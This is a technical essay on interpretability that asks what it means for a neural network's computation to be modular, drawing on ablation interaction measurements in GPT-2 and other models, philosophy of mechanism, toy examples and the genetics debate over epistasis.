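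Hanna and colleagues, who first described this circuit in 2023, presented the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 doesn't rely on MLP1. A pure chain should give negative interactions. MLP0 has negative interactions with each of the next three MLPs, between −0.29 and −0.39. But MLP2 has positive interactions with MLP1 (+0.22) and MLP3 (+0.13), so its function appears to overlap with theirs. Ablating MLP1 reduces performance by 0.37 and ablating MLP2 reduces it by 0.52, while ablating both reduces it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate reductions. Replacing the MLPs' outputs with those from individual contrasting prompts gave interactions with the same signs.

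*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to find groups of heads whose outputs line up with one another's inputs. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that behave as induction heads on repeated random text. Fixing the outputs of the whole group at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy such text, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone and a median of 1.9% for random sets matched in size and layers. The paper attributes the difference between the whole group and the five induction heads to redundant heads that have little effect individually. This may be right, but the comparison doesn't separate backup from dependence, because some of the other 25 heads could supply the induction heads with information. Ablating those 25 alone would be a useful check.

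Evidence from a newer model is limited. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for the indirect object circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five prompts with different names. For each prompt, a search over 364 heads and MLPs selected six that restored the right answer when their normal outputs replaced those from a contrasting prompt. One head appeared in all five circuits and another in four, but the other 16 selected components each appeared in three or fewer.

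Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each, Khemais set one head and one MLP to zero, separately and together, and found interactions equal to 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the separate effects. The 7% interaction was negative, although both components helped the model on that prompt. Three pairs, each from a different prompt, are too few to show how common interactions are in this model or which sign is typical.

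## What it means for a computation to be modular

The heads in the indirect object circuit interact strongly, with some backing up other heads and some depending on them. Whether this makes the circuit less modular depends on what "modular" means, and people use the word for at least five different properties.

| Property | A system has it if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Removing several parts has the summed effect of removing each one | Compare joint ablation with the sum of single ablations |
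| Near-decomposability | Parts influence each other more strongly, or faster, within groups than between them | Measure the influence between every pair and see whether the large values fall inside groups |
| Functional specialisation | Each part serves one function | Damage one part and see which functions suffer |
| Causal modularity | It is possible to change one mechanism while the others keep working by the same rules | Intervene on one part and check the rules for the rest |
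| Software modularity | Parts affect each other only through a narrow interface | Rebuild the inside of one part, keep its interface the same, and see whether anything else changes |

### Additivity and mere aggregates

The philosopher William Wimsatt worked out what it would take for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for a property of a system to be a mere aggregate, given some way of dividing the system into parts:

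- Intersubstitution: rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- Size scaling: adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its character.
- Reaggregation: taking the system apart and regrouping the parts leaves the property unchanged.
- Linearity: the parts don't help or hinder each other in producing the property.

The mass of a pile of rocks meets all four conditions, but the pile's stability does not, because it depends on how the rocks are arranged. An additive account of a neural network requires only linearity, because it can give each component a different score and does not have to rearrange the components.

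Like interactions, linearity depends on the scale. In a chain of ideal amplifiers, the total amplification is the product of the separate amplifications. Wimsatt still counts the total as an aggregate, because the products become sums on the decibel scale. He adds that this works only while the amplifiers stay in a single chain and never reach their limits. Real amplifiers distort very weak and very strong signals, so their order matters. In his view, a property usually looks like an aggregate because someone has held such conditions constant without noticing.

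Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between aggregates, composed systems and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters, but we can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be hard even to identify them. A trained network resembles an evolved system in that training adjusts all its components at once.

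### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon and Albert Ando set out the theory of near-decomposable systems in 1961 with an example about heat, which Simon used again in 1962. In the example, a building has outer walls that let no heat through, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then a few hours later each room has an almost even temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

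Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a table, with the cubicles of each room next to each other. The large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit $\varepsilon$. In such a system, each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

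Simon also applied the idea to economies, where most industries depend strongly on only a few others. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to almost everything. The residual stream of a transformer may need a similar exception, because every component reads from it and writes to it.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and the degree found depends on which influences a researcher measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the philosopher Carl Craver objects that we can say what counts as a part only after deciding what the mechanism does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly questions the assumption that each neural network has one true decomposition, and proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

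### Functional specialisation and software modularity

The idea of functional specialisation comes from neuroscience. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe the field's gold standard for establishing it as double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. They note that researchers often use a weaker proxy, whether a neuron responds more to one function than to another. This proxy is weaker because a neuron can respond to a function without contributing to it.

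Modularity in software depends mainly on what a programmer has to know about each component. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, describe conventional programs as components that interact through well-defined interfaces and behavioural contracts, so that engineers can check the whole by checking each component separately. Modularity in this sense differs from specialisation, because a component that does several jobs may be modular, and specialised components may depend on each other's inner workings.

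### Causal modularity

*Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) defends the causal Markov condition, which states, roughly, that once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that can give us more information about it are its own effects. The argument relies on modularity, the idea that an intervention can change the mechanism behind one variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others.

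Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, applies modularity to the parts of any mechanism. One of his examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, in which a gene makes a protein that blocks the genes for digesting lactose. If a mutation disables the blocking gene, the digestive genes stay on all the time, but they make their enzymes by the same process as before. Woodward contrasts this with psychologists' box diagrams of the mind, which rarely come with evidence that anyone could change one box without changing the others.

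Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, argues that many causal systems aren't modular. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, considers systems of equations in which every variable has a cause of its own:

$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\, x_j + u_i ,$$

where the $u_i$ can vary independently. Such systems are easy to study, because an experimenter can vary one $u_i$ while holding the rest fixed and see what follows. Cartwright's objection is that nothing guarantees them. In her example of a toaster, a lever moves the rack that holds the bread, and the same movement breaks the electric circuit. Because a bolt fixes the rack to the lever, nothing moves the rack alone while the toaster works as designed. If modularity were part of what causation means, she adds, it would be impossible to build a bomb that no one could defuse.

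Hausman and Woodward acknowledged gaps in their argument and restated it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). The *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) argues that the new version is still invalid, partly because their modularity principle covers only independence between pairs of variables. Checking only pairs can miss dependence among three or more variables, just as it can miss interactions among three or more components. If we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third.

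Causal modularity holds almost automatically for single components of a neural network. A researcher can overwrite any component's output without changing the weights of the others, so each of the others still computes the same function of its inputs. A description of what the components do may not stay accurate after such an intervention. For example, the backup heads of GPT-2 small contribute about three times as much once the name movers are ablated. A description that gives the backup heads a fixed contribution is then wrong, but one that specifies how they respond to their inputs could still be right.

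### Four hard cases

In a public address system, a microphone turns sound into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and a loudspeaker turns it back into sound. Suppose each of these three units contains two elements side by side, each of which adds 1 to the unit's gain. Every unit then doubles the signal, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Ablated | Output | Damage | Interaction |
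|---|---|---|---|
| One element | 4 | 4 | |
| Two elements of the same unit | 0 | 8 | 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Two elements of different units | 2 | 6 | 6 − 4 − 4 = −2 |
| One whole unit | 0 | 8 | |
| Two whole units | 0 | 8 | 8 − 8 − 8 = −8 |

The system is a clear example of modular design, because an engineer who knows the voltages at the sockets can replace any unit with another make. Yet the interaction between two units is as large as the whole output. Adding up the damage from ablating each unit separately gives 24, but ablating all three together does a damage of only 8. A logarithmic scale doesn't help, because ablating a unit reduces the output to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The interactions between pairs of elements are even more misleading. Of the 15 pairs, the three within a unit don't interact, and the twelve that span two units all do. A researcher who grouped the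 elements that interact most would put the boundaries in the wrong places.

The second case is a basement with two identical pumps, either of which can keep it dry. Each pump needs both its motor and its impeller. Ablating one pump does no damage, and ablating both floods the basement, so the interaction between the pumps is +1. The pumps exchange nothing, and they interact only because a second pump can't make a dry basement any drier. The motor and impeller of the same pump have an interaction of zero, while the motor of one pump has an interaction of +1 with either part of the other. Measured from the intact state, all the nonzero pairwise interactions between parts again cross the boundary between the pumps. Once one pump is gone, the motor and impeller of the other have an interaction of −1.

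A thermostat is an example of a switch. Suppose it turns on a heater on cold days and a cooler on hot days, half of all days are cold and half are hot, and the score is the fraction of comfortable days. Ablating either the heater or the cooler lowers the score by 0.5, and ablating both lowers it by 1, so the heater and cooler don't interact. If an ablated thermostat always turns on the heater, ablating it also lowers the score by 0.5. Ablating the cooler as well does no further damage, so the thermostat and the cooler have an interaction of −0.5. The thermostat and the heater have an interaction of zero. If the ablated thermostat turned on neither machine, it would have an interaction of −0.5 with each.

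The last case is a sum of 1,000 unspecialised parts, each of which adds 0.01 to the score on each of ten tasks. The parts have no interactions of any order. Ablating any 100 parts lowers all ten scores by 10%, so no ablation impairs one task and spares another. We could divide the parts into ten "modules" of 100 and find no interaction between them, but the same would be true of any other division.

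| | Sound system | Two pumps | Thermostat | Sum of 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nearly decomposable | Yes, by direct exchange | Yes, by direct exchange | Yes, by direct exchange | Only into single parts |
| Specialised | Yes | Both serve the same function | Yes | No |
| Causally modular | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, trivially |
| Narrow interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, trivially |

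Simon's table of heat flows recorded direct exchange between neighbours, and by that standard the three engineered systems are nearly decomposable. For example, the parts inside a real amplifier exchange many currents, while only one signal leaves it. If we used ablation interactions instead of heat flows, the sound system and the pumps would not count as nearly decomposable.

Tests for specialisation can also fail to detect it. Damaging any unit of the sound system silences the loudspeaker, so an experimenter who only listens to it can't tell that the units do different jobs. Damaging the heater or the cooler, by contrast, disrupts only that unit's function.

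### Why zero interaction settles so little

Zero interaction is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity in any of the other four senses. The sound system and the thermostat have the other four properties and still have strong interactions. The sum of 1,000 parts has no interactions, but none of its parts is specialised.

The sum trivially satisfies the other three definitions, so we need a different example to show that zero interaction doesn't guarantee them. Suppose part A adds 1 to the score on every question. Part B adds 2 on arithmetic and nothing on spelling, but if A is removed or replaced with a different design that also adds 1, B adds 2 on spelling and nothing on arithmetic. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average score is 2 with both parts, 1 with either one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero. But A strongly influences B, B doesn't keep to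 the same rule when A changes, and an engineer can't redesign A without changing what B does.

Measuring the interaction separately for each kind of question would reveal the problem, because it is −2 on arithmetic and +2 on spelling. Even if the interaction were zero on every input, that result would apply only to the output being studied. For example, the backup heads of GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the name movers mostly in ways that the logit difference doesn't measure.

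### Where the interactions lie

Interactions inside a proposed module are no objection to it, since its parts are supposed to work together. Interactions across its boundary need an explanation, and a simple interface may provide one. In the sound system, let $u$ be the gain of the microphone and $v$ the combined gain of everything else, so that the output is $uv$. Ablating a set $S$ of microphone elements lowers $u$ by $\Delta u$, and ablating a set $T$ of other elements lowers $v$ by $\Delta v$. The interaction is then

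$$I(S,T) = (u - \Delta u)\,v + u\,(v - \Delta v) - uv - (u - \Delta u)(v - \Delta v) = -\,\Delta u\,\Delta v .$$

One microphone element lowers $u$ by 1 and one amplifier element lowers $v$ by 2, which gives the −2 in the table of ablations. With $n$ components on one side of such a boundary and $m$ on the other, all $nm$ interactions between them can be computed from $n + m$ numbers.

Other patterns of interaction would require a wider interface. If the first microphone element fed only the first amplifier element and the second fed only the second, the interactions would be nonzero for the two matching pairs and zero for the other two. No single pair of drops could produce that table, because the two units would share two signals. If every component had its own pattern of interactions, drawing a boundary between the units would not simplify anything.

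The product formula applies only if the two sides multiply. A more general test uses two different ablations inside a module that have the same effect on what the module passes on. If the proposed interface is complete, the two ablations must also have the same effect on the final output, whatever is ablated outside the module. The two ablations that each remove one microphone element pass this test.

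In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 interactions between the nine upstream heads and the four S-inhibition heads. If one signal strength linked the two groups, and the groups multiplied like the stages of the sound system, 13 numbers, one per head, would account for all 36. The S-inhibition head that interacts most with one upstream head would also interact most with every other. L8H6 does interact most with all nine, which fits a one-number interface, though many other arrangements would produce the same ranking. Even if the interactions on each prompt follow the product formula exactly, their averages over prompts may not.

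### A formal definition for classifiers

Lee and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a trained classifier can be decomposed. They build one component per class from the original network. Each component uses only some of the network's units and scores only its own class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The network is decomposable if three conditions hold:

- Near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input could change the answer, the assembled components disagree with the original network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
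- The overlap between any two components, meaning the number of units they share divided by the number that either one uses, is at most $\gamma$.
- Each component leaves out at least a fraction $\eta$ of the network.

Lee and colleagues set these limits at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and treated the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores as near the boundary. A small BERT language model passed when sorting texts into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 0.36, but failed when sorting news into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers failed in every configuration. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models decompose and vision models don't, which is a strong claim given that one of the two language tasks failed.

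The two main conditions rule out different failures. One pruning method reached 1% disagreement on the 14-category task, but its overlap was 0.99 because it kept nearly the same units for every category.

The overlap limit is loose, however. Each component in the successful case kept half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would share about half of their units, an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap among the 91 pairs of components was 0.36, which means the two components shared 53% of their units. Typical pairs may share less, but the result is weak evidence that the classes use distinct parts of the network.

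Lee and colleagues draw the analogy with software, but their definition mostly tests functional specialisation, with classes as the functions. A classifier built like the sum of 1,000 parts would correctly fail it, because every class needs every part. A classifier built like the sound system would also fail if every class needed every element of all three stages, because the component for each class would then have to include the whole network.

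## How much interaction would count against modularity

Lee and colleagues attached numerical limits to their test of decomposition, such as an overlap of at most 0.5. A similar limit on interaction would be convenient, because a researcher could measure a network and declare it modular or not. Such a limit needs a measure of the total amount of interaction, and there are three natural candidates:

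- The share of interaction is the fraction of the variation in output, over a stated distribution of ablations, that no additive account can capture.
- The damage ratio is the damage from ablating a set of components together, divided by the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone. It equals 1 when the effects add.
- The held-out saving is the fall in prediction error on new ablations when a researcher adds interaction terms to an additive fit.

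The damage ratio takes the fewest runs to compute, but it is a poor basis for a threshold. For an AND of $n$ components it equals $1/n$, so it changes when a researcher divides the same mechanism more finely. For an OR the separate damages are all zero and the ratio is undefined. It also becomes erratic when helpful and harmful components offset each other. In GPT-2 small, the separate damages of the S-inhibition head L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 nearly cancel, and the ratio for the pair is −15. For the name movers and their backups, the joint damage is 1.30 and the separate damages sum to 0.67, so the ratio is 1.9. The share of interaction at least stays between 0 and 1.

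### One mechanism at different ablation rates

The AND of two components has output $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ each equal 1 if the corresponding component is present and 0 if it is ablated. If each component is kept independently with probability $q$, the output is 1 with probability $q^2$ and has variance $q^2(1-q^2)$.

Component A affects the output only when B is present, so its average effect is $q$, and the same holds for B. We can split the output accordingly:

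$$ab = q^2 + q(a-q) + q(b-q) + (a-q)(b-q).$$

The first three terms are the best additive account, because the last term is uncorrelated with every function of $a$ alone and every function of $b$ alone. Each of $a$ and $b$ has variance $q(1-q)$. The two additive terms therefore contribute a variance of $2q^3(1-q)$, and the interaction contributes $q^2(1-q)^2$. Their sum is $q^2(1-q)(1+q)$, the full variance, so

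$$\text{share of interaction} = \frac{q^2(1-q)^2}{q^2(1-q)(1+q)} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

An OR is an AND with the present and ablated states swapped, so its share is $q/(2-q)$. The same calculation gives $2h/(1-2h)$ for an XOR, where $h = q(1-q)$.

| Probability that each component stays in place | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 82% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
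| 0.1 | 82% | 5.3% | 22% |

The same AND of components A and B looks almost additive when the experimenter ablates each component 5% of the time and mostly interactive when the rate is 90%. At the 5% rate, B is nearly always present with A, so A appears to have a fixed effect. The interaction share is $s$ when the experimenter keeps each component with probability $q = (1-s)/(1+s)$, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. If a modular system could have an interaction share of at most 10%, the AND would count as modular whenever the experimenter ablated each component less than about 18% of the time.

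Light ablation also hides backups, despite the 90% in the table, because both members of a pair are rarely missing at once. Suppose a network's output is the sum of many independent pairs, half of them ANDs and half ORs of equal size. The share of interaction for the whole network is 33% at $q = 0.5$ but only 5% at $q = 0.95$. The network would therefore look 95% additive under light ablation, even though every component interacts with a partner and half the pairs are pure backups.

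Larger mechanisms are more interactive at the same $q$. For an AND of ten components, interactions account for 21% of the variance at $q = 0.95$ and 99% at $q = 0.5$.

A threshold would still misclassify systems if $q$ were fixed by convention. The sound system in the section on what modular means has three units of two elements each, and its output is the product of the three gains. At $q = 0.5$ its share of interaction is 37%, slightly more than for the AND. The sum of 1,000 unspecialised parts has a share of zero. A limit of 10% would therefore classify the sound system, the clearest example of modular design, as non-modular and the sum as modular.

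Zero is the only value of the share that carries over from one rate to another, and real networks don't reach it. If the share is exactly zero at some $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the output is additive for every combination of ablations, so the share is zero at every other rate too.

The reduction in held-out error also depends on the rate $q$. With plenty of noise-free runs, adding the pairwise term to a fit of the AND reduces the mean squared error by $q^2(1-q)^2$, which is 0.0625 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.0023 at $q = 0.95$. If measurement error is larger than 0.0023, a researcher working at $q = 0.95$ will see no gain from the pairwise term and may reasonably leave it out.

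### What the accuracy of additive scores reveals

The largest tests of additive accounts come from Shah and colleagues. Their method, COAR, ablates random sets of components together and fits one score per component to the results. To test the scores, they ablated new random sets and, for each image or text, correlated the predicted margins with the actual ones. The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.

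In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the correlation averaged 0.74 with 10% of the filters (the units that detect patterns in an image) ablated. In the larger ResNet-50, it averaged 0.65 with 5% ablated. Scores from ablating each ResNet-50 filter alone reached a correlation of only 0.34.

Squaring the correlations shows that the scores, after the best rescaling, account for 55% of the variation for ResNet-18 and 42% for ResNet-50. The best possible additive model would do at least as well as the fitted one, so interactions account for at most 45% and 58% of the variation, respectively, under these distributions of ablations.

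Part of that remainder is estimation error. When Shah and colleagues fitted the ResNet-18 scores to a fifth as many runs, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.65, although the network and its interactions were the same. The estimation error itself depends on interactions. A classifier's output for a given image and ablation is fixed, so if its components didn't interact, a regression with more runs than components would find every score exactly. Interactions act as noise that the regression has to average out, and it does this less well with fewer runs per component.

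A standard approximation for ordinary least squares gives an idea of the proportions. Let $V$ be the additive share, $N$ the number of components, $m$ the number of runs and $r = N/(m-N)$. The squared correlation on new ablations should be about

$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{V^2}{V + r(1-V)}.$$

Solving for $V$ gives the last column below. Of the two language models, Shah and colleagues tested GPT-2 on children's stories and Microsoft's Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

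| Model | Components ablated | Runs per component | Correlation | Upper limit on the share of interaction | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 22 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.4 | 0.65 | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 2.5% | 3.1 | 0.85 | 28% | 19% |
| Phi-2 | 2.5% | 1.8 | 0.66 | 56% | 31% |

The estimates are rough because they treat interactions as random noise and assume a plain regression. A fit that penalises large scores would have less estimation error, and the true shares would lie closer to the upper limits. As a check, the approximation predicts that cutting the runs to a fifth lowers a correlation of 0.70 to 0.63, close to the measured 0.65. If the approximation is about right, more than half of the apparent gap between GPT-2 and Phi-2 comes from Phi-2 having fewer runs per component. The models also differ in their tasks and in what counts as a component,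 which is one weight vector in GPT-2 and a block of ten in Phi-2.

Heavier ablation makes the additive scores less accurate, as it does for the AND. GPT-2's correlation was 0.89 when Shah and colleagues ablated 1% of the components, 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%. ResNet-18's was 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Scores tend to work best at the ablation rate used to fit them, which may explain ResNet-18's decline but can't explain GPT-2's, because GPT-2's scores came from 2.5% ablations and did better at 1%.

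The low correlation of single-ablation scores has another cause. Each score measures exactly what happens when one filter is missing and the other 22,719 are in place, so it has no estimation error, but the test ablates 1,136 filters at once. In an additive network, a filter would get the same score in both situations. With interactions the scores can differ, since a filter with a perfect backup scores zero when ablated alone but not in COAR's fit. COAR improves on single ablations because its scores average over the interactions. An additive account can therefore predict well even when there is a great deal of interaction.

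### Additive fits to a circuit and to a refusal

Erramilli ablated 239 sets of heads in GPT-2's name circuit, drawn from three groups: three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers. Each ablated head's output was replaced with its average, and the logit difference was measured over 256 pairs of names. Erramilli then fitted an additive model to the results and added interaction terms one at a time. The additive model let each group's effect be any function of the number of its heads ablated, so it could already represent some interaction within a group. Each added term was the product of the fractions of heads ablated in two groups.

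| Fit | R² on new sets | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| Adding name movers × backups | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| Adding name movers × negative name movers | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| Adding backups × negative name movers | 0.754 | 0.386 |
| Adding all three | 0.907 | 0.236 |

A separate fit with one score per head had an R² of 0.759, so additive models leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The three products explain more than half of that quarter. The rest may come from interactions between particular pairs of heads and among all three groups.

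The backup term adds little, although backup is the circuit's best-known interaction. When Erramilli removed whole groups on the same sentence template, removing the name movers caused damage of 0.46, removing the backups 0.35, and removing both 1.87. The interaction of +1.06 is larger than the two separate damages combined, and the damage ratio is 2.3. But the interaction reaches full strength only when all eleven heads are removed, and random sets rarely remove nearly all of them. There are only two negative name movers, so many random sets remove both. Their interaction with the name movers is also stronger than the backup interaction, averaging +1.83 over eight kinds of prompt.

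Two researchers could measure the same heads correctly and still disagree about how much backup matters. One who judged the circuit by the held-out saving would conclude that backup hardly matters, while one who judged it by the damage ratio would conclude that it dominates.

Erramilli's second case is the refusal of harmful requests by Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The components were one direction in each of eight layers that separates the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Erramilli pushed the model along combinations of these directions and measured how far the balance shifted between typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. On 128 new combinations, at a strength absent from the fitting data, an additive fit had an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairwise products raised the R² to 0.9835 but did not reduce the average error.

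The additive fit's higher R² on Qwen (0.983, against 0.752 on GPT-2) does not show that Qwen is more modular. The Qwen experiment pushed activations along chosen directions and removed nothing, and the pushes seem to have been gentle. The fit's average error on Qwen was about a hundredth of its error on GPT-2, so if both are in comparable units, the R² values imply that Qwen's responses varied about 25 times less. Interactions shrink faster than separate effects as the changes get smaller, so a gentle test favours an additive fit. Erramilli concludes only that the measured error does not justify the larger model, and notes that the interval for the improvement, −3.6% to +5.7%, does not rule out a useful gain.

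### How far apart the prompts are

In activation patching, the relative size of the interaction depends on the distance between the two prompts, much as it depends on the ablation rate in random ablation. Suppose the output is the product of two components, both equal to 1 on the normal prompt and $1-d$ on the contrasting one. Patching either alone causes damage $d$, and patching both causes $2d - d^2$. The interaction is $-d^2$, and its size relative to the summed damage of $2d$ is $d/2$. A slight change of prompt with $d = 0.1$ gives 5%, and a change that reduces both values to zero gives 50%.

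The rank correlations that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between noising and denoising follow the same pattern. They reach 0.996 for prompts that differ by one word, but fall to 0.15 for the name task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year-span task in the larger GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.60 for a test of gender bias. For the name task in the same model, it was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with unrelated ones, so the choice of contrasting sentence can determine whether the interaction matters.

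Rank correlations measure the size of interactions only indirectly. If every head's interaction were half of its denoising effect, the interactions would be large, but the two rankings would still be identical. The low correlations are therefore better evidence than the high ones, because 0.15 requires large and uneven interactions but 0.996 doesn't rule out large ones. For the closely matched prompts, the separate argument from distance and curvature makes small interactions likely.

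The design of compiled transformers is known. Of the 129 Tracr networks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, 99 had practically no interaction between any component and the rest. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Interaction appears when an operation combines the patched component's output with another quantity that also differs between the inputs, for example when it compares two counts. The compiler builds all 129 networks in the same way, so the 30 are as modular as the 99 in the sense a programmer would use.

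### The older dispute in genetics

Geneticists have had the same argument about genes for about a century. Most of the inherited variation within populations appears to be additive, meaning that we can predict it by giving each gene variant a fixed effect and adding up the effects. This is true even though genes act through chains of chemical reactions, which ought to make their effects depend on one another.

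Some of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, including every combination of variants, while fraternal twins share half on average and a smaller fraction of the combinations. If effects add and shared surroundings don't matter, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between fraternal twins. Interactions would make it more than twice. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, collected 86 traits from studies of Australian twins and found average correlations of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Shared surroundings lower the ratio and could in principle cancel the interactions exactly, but Hill and colleagues consider this unlikely.

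Their explanation is that interacting genes can produce additive variation. In one of their models, two genes have no effect of their own and matter only through how their variants match, much like an XOR. The additive share of the variation depends on how common the variants are:

| Frequency of the variant at both genes | Additive share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 14% |
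| 50% | 0% |

When one gene's variant is rare, nearly everyone has the same version of that gene, so the other gene's effect appears constant. Most variants in a population are rare, or so common that the alternative is rare. In a population of 1,000, with the mix of frequencies that theory predicts when variants don't affect survival, the additive share for this model is 92%. For a published pair of genes with an unusually strong interaction, Hill and colleagues found an additive share of 5% if both variants have a frequency of one half and 78% under the predicted mix.

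There are exceptions. If any one of 100 genes is enough to produce a trait, the additive share is close to zero under every mix of frequencies they tried, though they argue that such extreme cases don't fit the observed resemblance between relatives. Direct evidence for the role of frequency is weak. In crosses between inbred lines of maize, where variants have a frequency of one half, the additive share averaged 0.50, compared with 0.57 in ordinary outbred maize, a small difference in the expected direction.

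Other geneticists dispute the conclusion. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, argue that most of the genetic variation that persists under natural selection is non-additive, and that the additive part may be largely a by-product of it. Both sides accept that genes interact but disagree about the resulting variation. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) distinguishes biological epistasis, which is interaction between variants at the molecular level, from statistical epistasis, which is the departure of a population from a linear model. The share of interaction in a network corresponds to statistical epistasis.

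The geneticist Richard Lewontin had already explained why the two can differ, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each man built. Statisticians avoid the problem by dividing up the variation between walls instead, but the answer then depends on which walls they sampled.

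In one of Lewontin's examples, two genotypes' responses to temperature cross, so each does better in part of the range and neither does better overall. If most of the sampled environments are cold, the analysis finds a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction, although the opposite is true over the whole range. Lewontin concludes that a small measured interaction doesn't justify assuming additivity. If the system really is additive, the analysis finds no interaction whichever environments are sampled. This is the same asymmetry as for the AND, where a share of zero holds at every rate and any other share holds at only one.

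*Diversity and its causes* (2022) restates Lewontin's point as a question about which distribution of genotypes and environments should be the standard: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one history produced. Geneticists can defend the historical distribution because breeders work with existing populations, and additive variation predicts how those populations will respond to selection. Neural networks have no such default, because there is no existing population of GPT-2s with, say, a tenth of their heads missing. The experimenter always has to choose the ablation rate.

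### Reporting a measurement, and comparing groupings

Since no share of interaction means anything by itself, a researcher who reports one should state four things:

- The parts: which components the experiment ablated, and whether they were heads, filters, weight vectors or directions.
- The ablation distribution: how often each component was missing, whether the choices were independent, what replaced the missing outputs, and on which prompts. The number of runs per component belongs here too, because it limits how much of the misfit is due to interaction.
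- The reference state, if the report includes interactions counted from one state. In Erramilli's experiment, the three-way interaction among the head groups was +0.32 with average outputs as replacements and +0.60 with zeros.
- The output scale: logit difference, probability, margin or accuracy.

When Erramilli replaced random sets of thirteen heads with their average outputs, on one sentence template, group-by-group additive scores explained 75% of the variation in logit difference. Summarizing this as "the name circuit is 75% additive" omits the type of intervention, the single template, and the quantity measured.

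To relate an interaction measurement to modularity, a researcher needs proposed modules, which even a complete report of the measurement doesn't contain. The researcher can then fix all four choices, measure the interaction for every pair of components, and compare pairs within a proposed module with pairs that span two. Repeating the comparison for random groupings of the same components shows whether the difference is unusual. The ablation rate and the output scale then affect every grouping alike.

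In the sound system, for example, pairs inside a unit have an interaction of 0 when counted from the intact state, and pairs that span two units have −2. There are 15 ways to divide its six elements into three pairs, and only the correct one has an average interaction of 0 within its groups. If the experimenter also ablates the other elements at random, the −2 shrinks to $-2q$ and the 0 stays at 0, so the correct grouping can still be identified at any ablation rate. For the sum of 1,000 parts, all groupings tie, as they should for a system without modules.

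The sound system's modules interact less inside than across, the reverse of what Simon's table of heat flows would suggest. To count as modular, the proposed grouping needs to differ from random ones in a direction the researcher predicted. The sign of the interactions matters too. For the two pumps that each need a motor and an impeller, the average interaction is $-(1-q^2)$ inside a pump and $+q^2$ across pumps. These values always differ by 1, but their absolute sizes are equal at $q \approx 0.71$, so a researcher who ignored the signs would find no modules at that rate.

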